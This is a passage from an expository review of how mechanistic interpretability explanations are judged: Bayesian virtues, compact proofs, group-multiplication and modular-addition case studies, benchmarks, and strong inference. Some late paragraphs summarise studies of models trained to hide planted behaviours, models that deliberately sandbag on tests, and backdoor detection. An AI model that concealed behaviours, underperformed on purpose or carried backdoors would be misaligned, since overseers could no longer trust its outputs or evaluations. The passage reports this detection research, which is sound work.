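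Some virtues are easier than others to judge without a rival. A lone explanation can still fail a test of consistency or falsifiability. Fruitfulness also keeps most of its value, because new results can still contradict the explanation. Researchers can test whether an explanation is hard to vary by editing it to create rivals, but these rivals will all be similar to the original. The two algorithms for XOR, for example, could each score higher than any small edit of it, and testing those edits would not turn up the other algorithm. Under the formula, an explanation also counts as hard to vary even if small edits make it only slightly worse, whereas the phrase suggests they should make it much worse.

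Accuracy alone is a poor basis for grading an explanation, because it is only the P(E|H) term from the earlier Bayesian calculation. Simplicity also requires a comparison, since a 95-bit description is long or short only relative to something else.

### Do the virtues indicate truth?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that explanatory virtues are evidence of truth, but they refer readers to a book by the philosopher Samuel Schindler for a detailed defence and don't test the claim on neural networks. Bayes' rule clearly connects accuracy and fruitfulness to truth. The case for unification is weaker, since pangenesis, Darwin's theory of heredity, did very well on it and was false.

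Measures of simplicity can also disagree. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, and it takes about 95 bits to specify which 26 are in the circuit. A circuit made of all 36 heads in the last three layers would have more parts, but specifying it would take only about 6 bits, because there are just 78 ways to choose a run of consecutive layers. The 26-head circuit is therefore more parsimonious, since it has fewer parts, but the 36-head circuit is more concise, since it takes fewer bits to specify. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that judging SAEs by description length instead of by the number of active features made the feature-based explanation unique, though an explanation that a measure singles out may not be the true one.

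An account may also be simple only to us. Conciseness depends on background knowledge, and a network's differs from ours, as the "mine" and "yours" labels in Othello-GPT illustrate. In their companion paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless this is true, but that isn't evidence that it is true. Their better argument is that a network can generalise only by exploiting regularities in its data, so there should be something simpler to find than a list of memorised answers. Still, an algorithm that is short in the network's terms could be very long in ours.

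### Why predictions count for more than fit

Fruitfulness, the ability to predict new results, is the most useful virtue for judging an explanation that has no rivals. Researchers choose their explanations after seeing the old results, so fitting those results is weaker evidence than predicting new ones, even though Bayes' rule has no term for when an experiment was done.

Suppose a researcher has the results of ten interventions, each of which either changed the model's answer or didn't, so there are 1,024 possible patterns of results. If the explanation has enough adjustable details, such as which heads are backups, the researcher could have made it fit any pattern. A good fit was then certain whether or not the explanation is true, so if the explanation had a probability of 0.3 before the fit, it still has a probability of 0.3 afterward.

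Now the researcher fixes every detail of the explanation and predicts the results of ten new interventions. Assume that a true explanation gets all ten right and that a false one has an independent one-half chance of getting each right. A false explanation then has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so if all ten predictions succeed, the probability that the explanation is true rises from 0.3 to about 0.998.

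That figure is too high if most plausible rivals make the same predictions. If a false explanation has a 0.9 probability of getting each prediction right, it has a 0.35 probability of getting all ten right, and the probability that the explanation being tested is true is only about 0.55. The researcher should therefore choose interventions on which the explanation is likely to fail if it is false.

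Old results can also count as new if the researcher set them aside while forming the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this to testing a model on data outside its training set. They distinguish new data of the same kind from observations that someone seeks out to refute the explanation, which are a harder test.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a way to grade an explanation against the network itself. They trained 151 small networks to output the largest of four numbers, each between 0 and 63. The networks had one attention head and no MLP, and were right 99.92% of the time on average. The method has four steps:

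1. Work out how the network does the task. Here the head pays more attention to larger numbers (about 3.4 times more for each increase of 1) and copies the number it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters.
2. Write a program that reads the network's weights and uses this explanation to avoid checking every input. Wherever the explanation is silent, the program assumes the worst.
3. Prove that the program can never return more than the true accuracy, whatever weights it receives.
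4. Run the program on the actual weights. The result is a guaranteed lower bound on the network's accuracy, and the proof consists of the theorem and the record of the run.

The theorem holds for all weights, so a wrong explanation produces a low guarantee or a slow program, not a false guarantee. The grade therefore depends on how close the bound comes to the true accuracy and how much computation the bound takes.

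Brute force is the reference. It uses no explanation and simply runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | 95.31% | 2²⁵ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| Sub-cubic, without one mathematical trick | 34.9% | 2²¹ |

The cubic proof needs only part of the explanation. To show that the network is right on 10, 50, 20, 31, it checks simpler sequences such as 10, 50, 10, 31 and 20, 50, 20, 31, which have at most three different numbers. If the network gets all the relevant simpler sequences right, it must get the original right too. The proof therefore takes about four million times less computation than brute force, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The sub-cubic proofs use the whole explanation. The one in the table takes 16 times less computation than the cubic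 proof, but its guarantee is much weaker.

These grades don't require a rival. A guarantee of 0% accuracy takes no computation, and brute force gives the exact accuracy but takes the most. An explanation earns credit when it gives a tighter guarantee for the computation used than these two extremes would suggest. Gross and colleagues also found that, among networks given equally long proofs, the bounds were tighter for those that followed the explanation more closely.

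But the grade also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. The last two rows of the table use the same explanation of the network, but a better way of bounding sums doubled the guarantee. So a low bound can mean that the explanation is poor or that the proof is clumsy.

### Two incompatible accounts of one task

In 2023 two teams studied small networks with the same design and training task, and published explanations that can't both be right. The main task was to combine two shuffles of five cards into the single shuffle that has the same effect. There are 120 shuffles, and so 14,400 pairs. The shuffles, together with the rule for combining them, form a group called S₅.

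Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the networks multiply matrices. A representation ρ of a group assigns a matrix to each shuffle so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. On this account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them in its hidden neurons, and scores each possible answer c by

$$\operatorname{tr}\left(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\right)$$

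where tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. When c is the right answer, the three matrices multiply to the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace.

Four lines of evidence supported the explanation. Two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's output scores. The input and output weights consisted almost entirely of the same two representations. The entries of the product matrix could be read from the hidden neurons. Removing the parts the explanation treats as noise did not hurt performance, while removing the parts it relies on destroyed performance.

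In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case where the matrices are the numbers 1 and −1. They concluded that the neurons sort shuffles into sets called cosets, such as all the shuffles that move the card in place 1 to place 5.

Suppose a neuron tests whether the combined shuffle belongs to that set. The first shuffle moves the card from place 1 to some other place or leaves it there, and the second must move it from that place to place 5. The neuron receives a number for the place where the first shuffle puts the card (4, 2, 0, −2 or −4). From the second shuffle, it receives the negative of the number for the place whose card ends up in place 5. The sum is zero if and only if the two places match, so a non-zero sum rules out every answer in the set. Twenty-five such tests are enough to identify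 a shuffle.

Stander and colleagues argued that most of the evidence for matrices fits cosets equally well. They also tested a prediction of the coset account. The networks' neurons replace negative sums with zero, so each neuron fails to detect some of the mismatches. Taking the absolute value instead, which makes negative sums positive, should therefore help a network that works with cosets. They made this change in 128 trained networks and the loss fell, which the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

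The coset account's predictions could evidently succeed even if the account was false, so their success is weaker evidence for cosets than the standard of fruitfulness suggests. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated the interventions on a network for which the coset account could not hold, and the effects were in the same direction.

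### What the proofs showed

Wu and colleagues found structure that both teams had missed. With four cards, one can picture this structure as a tetrahedron, because every shuffle corresponds to a rotation or reflection that rearranges its four corners. With five cards, the simplest version has five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. The networks' neurons correspond to pairs of such points.

This explains what both teams saw. The matrices of the representation move the points, and the shuffles that move a given point to the same place form a coset. Both teams had described individual neurons correctly, but neither had worked out how the neurons combine. In the new account, there is a neuron for every pair of points, and all of these neurons share one direction. If so, the network treats all pairs of shuffles alike, and checking one pair is enough.

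To turn this account into a proof, Wu and colleagues built an idealised network that follows it exactly. They calculated how far the idealised network scores the right answer above every other answer, and how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the right answer leads by 5 and the differences can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must be right on that input.

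They tried this on 100 networks trained on S₅. The coset account gave a guarantee of 0% every time. Their own account gave an average guarantee of 50.4%, with near 100% for roughly half of the networks and 0% for the others. It took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 for brute force.

When they inspected the failures, they found that many of these networks departed from the account, for example by lacking neurons for some pairs of points. Among the 55 networks without such departures, the average guarantee was 91.7%. That figure is a little inflated, because they looked for departures after seeing which proofs had failed. Still, the failures led them to networks they didn't understand. The earlier descriptions couldn't have done this, because all 100 networks fitted both.

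A guarantee of 0% doesn't refute the coset account, which is partly right. Wu and colleagues concede that they may have translated it into a proof too pessimistically. They conclude that a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation but a poor bound is only weak evidence against it, while interventions are better at refuting explanations than at supporting them. Even if an explanation yields a tight bound, a different explanation might yield one too.

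The case is also a problem for judging explanations by virtues such as simplicity and unification. In early 2023 the matrix account took three lines to state, agreed with four kinds of evidence, and covered every finite group, including an earlier explanation of modular addition as a special case. A researcher grading it without a rival would have given it high marks for both virtues. But it did not explain how the hidden neurons worked, and a researcher who tried to turn it into a proof would have had to confront that gap.

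### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock face, where 5 hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a small network did it by placing both numbers on a circle and adding their angles, an algorithm later called the "clock". Zhong and colleagues then found that networks with a simpler attention mechanism used a "pizza" algorithm, which averages the two points and doubles the angle of the result. The scores for a possible answer c are

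$$\text{clock: }\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)\qquad \text{pizza: }\left|\cos\tfrac{k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

where k sets how quickly the numbers go round the circle. The extra factor in the pizza score is close to zero when a and b are on opposite sides, because their average is then near the centre and has no clear angle.

Their outputs should therefore be easy to tell apart, but those of supposed pizza networks looked more like the clock's. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains that these networks also use a second value, 2k, which compensates where the pizza algorithm fails. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues also worked out how the MLP doubles the angle. Each neuron contributes the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, and the sum approximates an integral that gives the right score. From this they derived a useful bound on the MLP's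 errors without running it on every input.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of similar candidates, which the paper calls an approximate coset. The right answer is where these sets overlap.

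Their account unifies more than the clock or the pizza does, but it is less precise. It leaves open whether a particular network adds angles or averages points, so the clock and the pizza are still rivals on that question.

### Can proofs work for larger models?

The main obstacle is noise. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 errors, each of size 0.01 and in a random direction. The errors will mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 0.1, but a proof has to allow for them all pointing the same way, which gives a total of 1. Gross and colleagues had this problem even with one-layer networks, where multiplying a few approximated matrices produced a worst-case error orders of magnitude larger than the real one. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

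Another obstacle is that researchers have had to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a general recipe for these proofs that starts from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that reconstructs the activations of several layers from one list of features. The recipe gives useful bounds within a single MLP layer of a 33-million-parameter model, but not for the whole model. Much of the error arises when several features act on the same neuron. Training the crosscoder to avoid this raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss in reconstruction quality.

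Other recent work proves narrower claims about larger models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends findings about attention from a single input to a bounded region around it. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) calculates, one layer at a time, the largest error an SAE can make when synonyms replace words in a sentence. It found that these errors grow in GPT-2's later layers.

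Retraining one GPT-2 SAE with this test in mind reduced the guaranteed maximum error by about 90%. Even then, Ladner and Althoff could prove that only two or three of the 20 strongest features would survive the substitutions. Some of this instability may come from GPT-2 itself. Its next-word prediction changed in 21% of cases when they replaced a single word, so a faithful explanation should sometimes change too.

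Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the typical case instead of the worst case. Christiano, Neyman and Xu proposed heuristic arguments for this purpose in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). These arguments treat quantities as unrelated until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. For the 100 small errors, such an argument would give about 0.1 instead of 1. This estimate is weaker than a proof because a later argument could overturn it. But as *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) points out, the approach could also apply to networks without a compact explanation that a person could understand.

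## Do the checks give the right answer when the mechanism is known?

Apart from proofs, the checks described so far are experiments that can give the wrong answer. Yavuz's capital-city neurons showed that a wrong explanation can pass a comparison with random neurons, but not how often this happens. To measure this, researchers need networks whose mechanism they already know, so they can run a check on both right and wrong explanations.

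### What the error rates are for

Suppose a check passes 90% of right explanations, and an explanation with a prior of 0.3 passes it. If the check also passes 40% of wrong explanations, the probability rises to

$$\frac{0.9\times0.3}{0.9\times0.3+0.4\times0.7}=\frac{0.27}{0.55}\approx0.49$$

If the check passes only 5% of wrong explanations, the probability that the explanation is right rises to 0.27/0.305, or about 0.89. Without knowing how often the check passes wrong explanations, the researcher can't tell which probability applies. A failure is easier to interpret, because it lowers the probability to about 0.07 in the first case and 0.04 in the second.

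The error rates are uncertain. If 1 of 20 wrong explanations passes, the best estimate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 25%. At that rate, a pass would raise the probability that an explanation is right to only about 0.61.

### Networks with a known mechanism

*Tracr* (2023), a compiler by David Lindner and colleagues, is the oldest source of known mechanisms in common use. It translates a program in RASP, a small programming language, into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. For example, a program might compute the share of letters so far that are "x", which for "c x a" gives 0, 1/2 and 1/3. In the compiled network, one MLP marks each "x" with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks. Lindner and colleagues compare doing interpretability without such networks to inventing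 a microscope lens without ever pointing it at a familiar shape.

Compiled weights are unusually tidy. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to recover the program from them. It reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of the programs it produced computed the right function. Nobody can do this for a language model, so a method that works on compiled networks may fail on ordinary ones.

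In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) made the weights more realistic by training them. They assigned each step of a program to a part of a network, then trained the network so that copying a part's activation from another input changed the output as the same swap in the program would. They also trained it so that parts outside the circuit had no effect on the output. IIA is based on the same swaps, so this training makes the right explanation pass. These networks are therefore poor evidence of how often IIA rejects a right explanation.

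Newer tools put known algorithms inside real language models. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) trains a language model to contain a compiled algorithm, and *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) writes circuits directly into a language model's weights without further training. These models are closer to the real problem because the known circuit sits among many unknown ones. But if the model could already do the task, it may end up with two mechanisms for doing so.

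Researchers can also plant a behaviour by training a language model further on examples of it. They then know what the model has learned to do, but not which parts do it.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) provides standard tests for interpretability methods. Its tasks are the drink task, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, school science questions, and a task on facts about cities that appears only in the second half of the benchmark. It tests the methods on four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B, and on one InterpBench-style network with a known circuit for the drink task.

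The first half tests methods that find circuits. Each method ranks a model's connections by importance, and MIB builds circuits of different sizes from the top of the ranking. If a circuit C contains a share k of all connections, its faithfulness is

$$f(C_k)=\frac{m(C_k)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where m is the logit difference, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. MIB then computes two areas over all sizes:

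$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk\qquad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk$$

CPR is higher when circuits perform the task well, and CMD is zero when circuits of every size match the model. If f were 1.2 at every circuit size, CPR would be 1.2 and CMD would be 0.2.

For the known circuit, Mueller and colleagues could use a better measure, AUROC, which is the probability that a connection from the true circuit ranks above one from outside it. AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for random guessing.

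| Method | CMD, drink task in GPT-2 (lower is better) | AUROC, known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Patching every connection in turn | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Gradient-based estimate of patching (EAP-IG-activations) | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Simpler gradient estimate with averages (EAP, mean) | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Information flow routes, which involve no intervention | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.44 |

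Patching every connection in turn did best in GPT-2 but worse than a random ranking on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues point out that they ran this method on fewer examples because it is slow, and that it measures each connection separately. The two columns come from different networks, and one known circuit is a small sample, but the table gives little reason to assume that a method with an excellent CMD has found the right connections.

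The second half of MIB tests methods for locating a variable of a proposed algorithm inside a model. One such variable is the carry in addition, which is 1 in 17 + 25. If a researcher replaces the activation that holds the carry with the one from 30 + 47, where there is no carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. Distributed Alignment Search was generally the best method, but for the carry it reached an IIA of only 65% in Llama's best layer and 35% in Gemma's. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may store it non-linearly. Without knowing the mechanism, we can't tell whether the method or the hypothesis was at fault.

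*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a public competition on MIB. Three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods. One method, which combined several methods' rankings, raised the best CPR on GPT-2's drink task from 2.30 to 2.43. Another, which dropped connections whose effects were inconsistent, lowered the best CMD for Gemma on the easier science questions from 0.04 to 0.03. None of the eight methods has a score on the known circuit, so we can't tell whether these gains in faithfulness come from more accurate circuits.

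In the variable-finding half of MIB, one team made larger gains, partly by using non-linear maps. Sutter and colleagues found that a flexible map can fit an algorithm that the network doesn't use, so these gains call for some caution. MIB's hidden test questions offer some protection against this problem.

### How often does a faithfulness score favour the worse circuit?

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, measured an error rate for faithfulness. They took ten InterpBench networks and four published circuits from ordinary language models, and made versions of each circuit that had the same size but different parts. For each pair of circuits, they checked whether the one with the higher faithfulness score also did better on new prompts, which on most tasks meant giving the model's own answer more often.

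Geng and colleagues compared the known InterpBench circuits with altered versions. When they replaced activations with ones from other prompts, the score favoured the worse circuit in 0% to 9% of pairs, depending on the network. When they used zeros instead, the range was 0% to 77%. In one network, the circuits that the score wrongly favoured gave the model's answer 61 percentage points less often, on average, than the circuits they were paired with. The comparison slightly favours activations from other prompts, because Geng and colleagues also used these when they measured performance on the new prompts.

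The error rate also depended on where the circuits came from. On the four language-model tasks, the worse of two altered circuits got the better score in 4% to 8% of pairs. For circuits found by automated search methods, this happened in 13% to 24% of pairs, although the difference in quality was usually small. A researcher who calibrates a check on random wrong explanations may therefore underestimate how often it passes the wrong explanations people actually propose.

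Combining scores helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Across all three kinds of replacement, the main score was wrong for about 29% of the pairs from search methods. If two other scores were wrong equally often and independently, all three would be wrong together about 2% of the time, but they were wrong together 8.5% of the time.

Geng and colleagues trace these errors to the replaced activations, which put the circuit in conditions that never occur in the intact model. Restoring some of the original activations outside the circuit corrected 96 of 100 selected errors. They allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, but required each correction to work on new prompts too.

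Their standard for a better circuit is still based on behaviour, so it can't always identify the mechanism. In one InterpBench network, a search method found 30 different circuits of the same size as the known one, and on average they gave the model's answer 100% of the time. A test of behaviour alone would pass all 30, but at most one of them can be the known circuit. Some of the others may differ from it only slightly.

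### Recovering what someone planted

AI agents can now carry out a whole investigation, which makes it practical to test the process from first guess to final explanation on networks whose mechanism is known. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave agents 84 InterpBench networks with the circuit already marked. For each of 163 components, the agent examined the activations, proposed a role and tested it by intervention.

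The best agent assigned 79% of components to the correct one of five role categories, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common category. Another agent described 83% of the tasks correctly. Describing the components in detail was harder, and no agent scored above 0.59 out of 1.

A correct description of the task was poor evidence that an agent had tested anything. On 31 of the circuits, a general coding agent without the prescribed steps described the task correctly as often as the structured agent did, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In four cases, it guessed from the examples without loading the network.

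*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) examines problems with grading agents by their agreement with published explanations. An agent may have memorized the published answer, and that answer may be incomplete, as the drink-task circuit was.

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested whether interpretability tools help to recover a planted rule. The researchers trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts, only one to four of which mattered. Another model saw ten decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the rest.

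When the trained models gave no explanation of their decisions, the predictor was right 75.0% of the time without a tool. The best gradient-based tool raised this to 79.7%. Accuracy was 74.9% with SAE features and 73.3% with circuit tracing. Zhong and colleagues also tested directly whether each tool scored the facts in the rule higher than the others. The gradient-based tools had an AUROC above 0.79, but SAE features had about 0.50, which is no better than chance, so their scores shouldn't change anyone's belief about the rule.

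In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as constant flattery or scepticism about AI regulation, in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, and trained the models not to admit to them. An agent that could only chat with a model identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which made the model continue many varied texts, raised this to 58.0%. But a run counted as a success if any of ten guesses was right, so these figures are a poor measure of false alarms. One tool, meant to make models more honest, often made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the success rate fell to 22.3%.

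Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) included harmless models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, so they could count false alarms as well as misses. One team of researchers prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on tests. A second team tried to find those two. They caught one, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. Only one of the four flagged models was underperforming, a smaller share than the two in five overall, so a flag was worse than no evidence. Without the harmless models, the study would have shown only that the second team caught one of two. The first team had tried to mislead the second, however, and five models are too few to estimate a general error rate.

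### Do the error rates carry over?

An error rate measured on one set of networks may not hold for another. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a detector for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off. Its published false-positive rate came from models trained with a single recipe. In a later test that varied the recipe, the detector wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained with smaller steps than usual. With rescaled measurements, it flagged none of the six and still caught all 50 models with backdoors. But a detector that wrongly flagged 30% of clean models would flag none of six about 12% of the time.

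The step from artificial to natural mechanisms is larger. Khan and colleagues also tried three of their agents on a ten-component arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written the best descriptions for the artificial circuits, explained only one component correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight. Gemini often treated signals that only correlated with the answer as causes of it. This test covered only one natural circuit.

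Some evidence suggests that compiled programs resemble what networks learn. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) often recovered simple RASP programs from small transformers that had learned to handle inputs longer than those in training. This supports using compiled networks to calibrate checks for small algorithmic tasks, but it is much weaker support for using them to calibrate checks on how a language model recalls a film.

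Planted behaviours may be easier to find than learned ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) for the finding that the narrow finetuning used to plant behaviours changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations. In their own study, the average success rate across tools ranged from 22.2% to 51.3%, depending on how they had trained the models. Zhong and colleagues reasonably conclude that a tool's failure in such favourable conditions is more informative than its success.

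Attempts to plant a behaviour in a model sometimes fail. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models with a preregistered test, which required a model to show the behaviour on more than half of the relevant prompts and clearly more often than an ordinary model. Only seven passed. Anyone who used the other six to calibrate a tool might fault the tool for missing a behaviour the model barely showed.

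A test can also fail to distinguish a known mechanism from others. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) describes two compiled programs that detect the letters "ab" in different ways but produced identical outputs at all 98 positions tested. It then tested which pair of features best described what selected components of the networks did. At the main components, the true pair beat all 500 random pairs. At the components that produce the final output, all 500 random pairs tied with it, so the test could not identify the true pair there.

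A network can have a second correct description even when we know how it was built. InterpBench's training ensures that a network responds to swaps as the intended program does, but another program could match the network equally well, as several did in Méloux and colleagues' tiny networks. If a supposedly wrong explanation passes a check, the researcher should find an intervention for which it and the intended program predict different results before counting the pass as an error, because the explanation may also be correct.

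## How can researchers produce more candidates?

An experiment can distinguish between two explanations only if somebody has stated both. In *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1890), the geologist Chamberlin explained why people tend to stop at one. Someone who thinks of an explanation becomes attached to it, as a parent does to a child, and then notices the facts that fit and overlooks the others. Calling it a working hypothesis does little to prevent this, because a working hypothesis easily becomes a "ruling theory". Chamberlin's remedy was to develop every reasonable explanation from the outset, so that the investigator doesn't favour one.

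Chamberlin also thought that a single cause was often not enough. Some geologists attributed the basins of the Great Lakes to old river valleys, others to glaciers, and others to the bending of the earth's crust. Chamberlin believed that all three had contributed and that what remained was to work out how much each had done. A geologist with only one hypothesis would have found good evidence for it and stopped there.

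Platt (1964), in *Strong Inference*, turned this advice into a routine. Researchers list alternative hypotheses, devise an experiment in which every possible outcome would rule out at least one, run it, and repeat with finer versions of the hypotheses that survive. Platt credited this routine with molecular biology's rapid progress. Francis Crick's blackboard in Cambridge typically had the newest result at the top, two or three explanations below it (or a list of mistakes the experimenter might have made), and then experiments that could reduce the number of possibilities.

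There is little evidence that this routine causes progress, since Platt mostly described two fields that were already doing well. *Strong Inference: rationale or inspiration?* reports severe criticism of the way Platt idealised them. *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses: Is It A Chimera?* quotes a critic named Johnson, who objects instead that testing every possible answer is unrealistic, and says that scientists weigh the options quickly and test one. That is a fair point about fields where an experiment takes months, but experiments on a neural network are often quick, so ideas are the scarce resource.

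Researchers still can't make a complete list of candidates. In 1958 the physicist Leo Szilard told biologists that there were "only about 5 different ways" in which cells could make proteins, but one of Méloux and colleagues' tiny XOR networks had about 45,500 interpretations. Researchers will usually have to list kinds of explanation, then subdivide the kinds they can't rule out.

### Two accounts of learning from examples

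Given the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a language model may answer "Cairo" without being told to name capitals. This is in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from its prompt without any change to its weights.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If "Darcy" followed "Mr" earlier in a text and "Mr" appears again, the head attends to "Darcy" and makes the model more likely to predict it next. Olsson and colleagues suggested that large models also use a looser version, which matches similar text rather than identical text.

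Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models, ablated heads more than 50,000 times and gave six arguments linking induction heads to in-context learning. Induction heads form early in training, just as in-context learning suddenly improves. Changing the architecture so that the heads form at a different time moves the improvement too. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduces in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues said that their evidence for large models was mostly correlational and that other explanations were possible. They chose to measure in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

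Two groups, Todd and colleagues and Hendel and colleagues, then independently found function vectors. A function vector is a compact representation of a task, such as "give the capital", that researchers can extract from the outputs of certain attention heads. Adding it to a model's activations can make the model do the task without any useful examples.

Platt's routine gives a template for studying a case like this:

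| Step | Filled in for few-shot learning |
|---|---|
| 1. Fix the question and the measure | Which heads does the model need to learn a task from a few examples? Measure the share of right answers. |
| 2. List candidates, including "several at once" and "none of these" | (a) Induction heads, (b) function vector heads, (c) both, (d) neither |
| 3. Find an experiment on which they disagree | Remove the induction heads that are not function vector heads, then do the reverse, then remove both groups. Compare with random heads. |
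| 4. Write down each prediction | (a) Of the separate removals, only the first hurts. (b) Only the second hurts. (c) Both hurt if the model needs both groups. If either group is enough, only the joint removal hurts. (d) No removal hurts more than removing random heads. |
| 5. Run it and subdivide what survives | If (b) survives, ask what the function vector heads do. |

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, ran the two separate removals on 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head two scores. The induction score measures whether a head attends to the right place in a repeated sequence of random tokens. For the function vector score, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, replaced the head's output with its average on unshuffled prompts, and measured how much this helped the model give the right answer.

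In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% for both induction and function vector scores, and in the others the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the scores were correlated. In most models, the top function vector heads were at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. Removing many induction heads will therefore also remove some heads that carry function vectors.

Yin and Steinhardt removed heads and measured accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used for scoring. Removing the top induction heads hurt accuracy more than removing random heads did, which seemed to support (a). When they spared the top 2% of function vector heads, most of this effect disappeared. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads did about as little damage as removing random ones. Removing function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads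 still did substantial damage, and the gap grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two removals did about equal damage.

The ranking was reversed on Olsson and colleagues' measure. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function vector heads, although the difference shrank in larger models. So the two accounts were only partly rivals. Induction heads help to explain why a model predicts later tokens better than earlier ones, but they are a poor explanation of why it outputs "Cairo".

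The test of few-shot accuracy somewhat favored function vector heads, because the function vector score already measures a head's effect on few-shot answers, while the induction score only measures where a head attends in random text. Using different tasks for the test doesn't fully remove this advantage. But the advantage doesn't explain why removing the induction heads had so little effect.

### What later experiments changed

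In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared about 1,000 steps into training and function vector heads after about 16,000. Many function vector heads had first been induction heads, and Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. They proposed two new candidates, that induction heads are a stepping stone to function vector heads or that function vector heads combine induction with some other mechanism. They found the second harder to reconcile with their ablations, and suggested testing the first by removing induction heads during training.

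Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) did something close to this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained a billion-parameter model but ignored its errors on any token it could have predicted by copying from an earlier repetition. These tokens made up 31.7% of the training text. Only one of the model's 128 heads ever became a strong induction head, compared with 12 in an ordinary model. When they instead ignored errors on the same number of randomly chosen tokens, the model still learned to copy.

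On 34 tasks that require more than copying, the altered model scored 19.5% and the ordinary one 20.6%. When no example in the prompt had the same answer as the question, the altered model scored 22.1% and the ordinary one 15.1%. Function vector heads still formed and still mattered. The sudden appearance of many induction heads is therefore not necessary for this kind of learning. Some copying remained, so it could still be a weaker stepping stone. The main results come from one random seed, though two more seeds and a larger model gave similar results.

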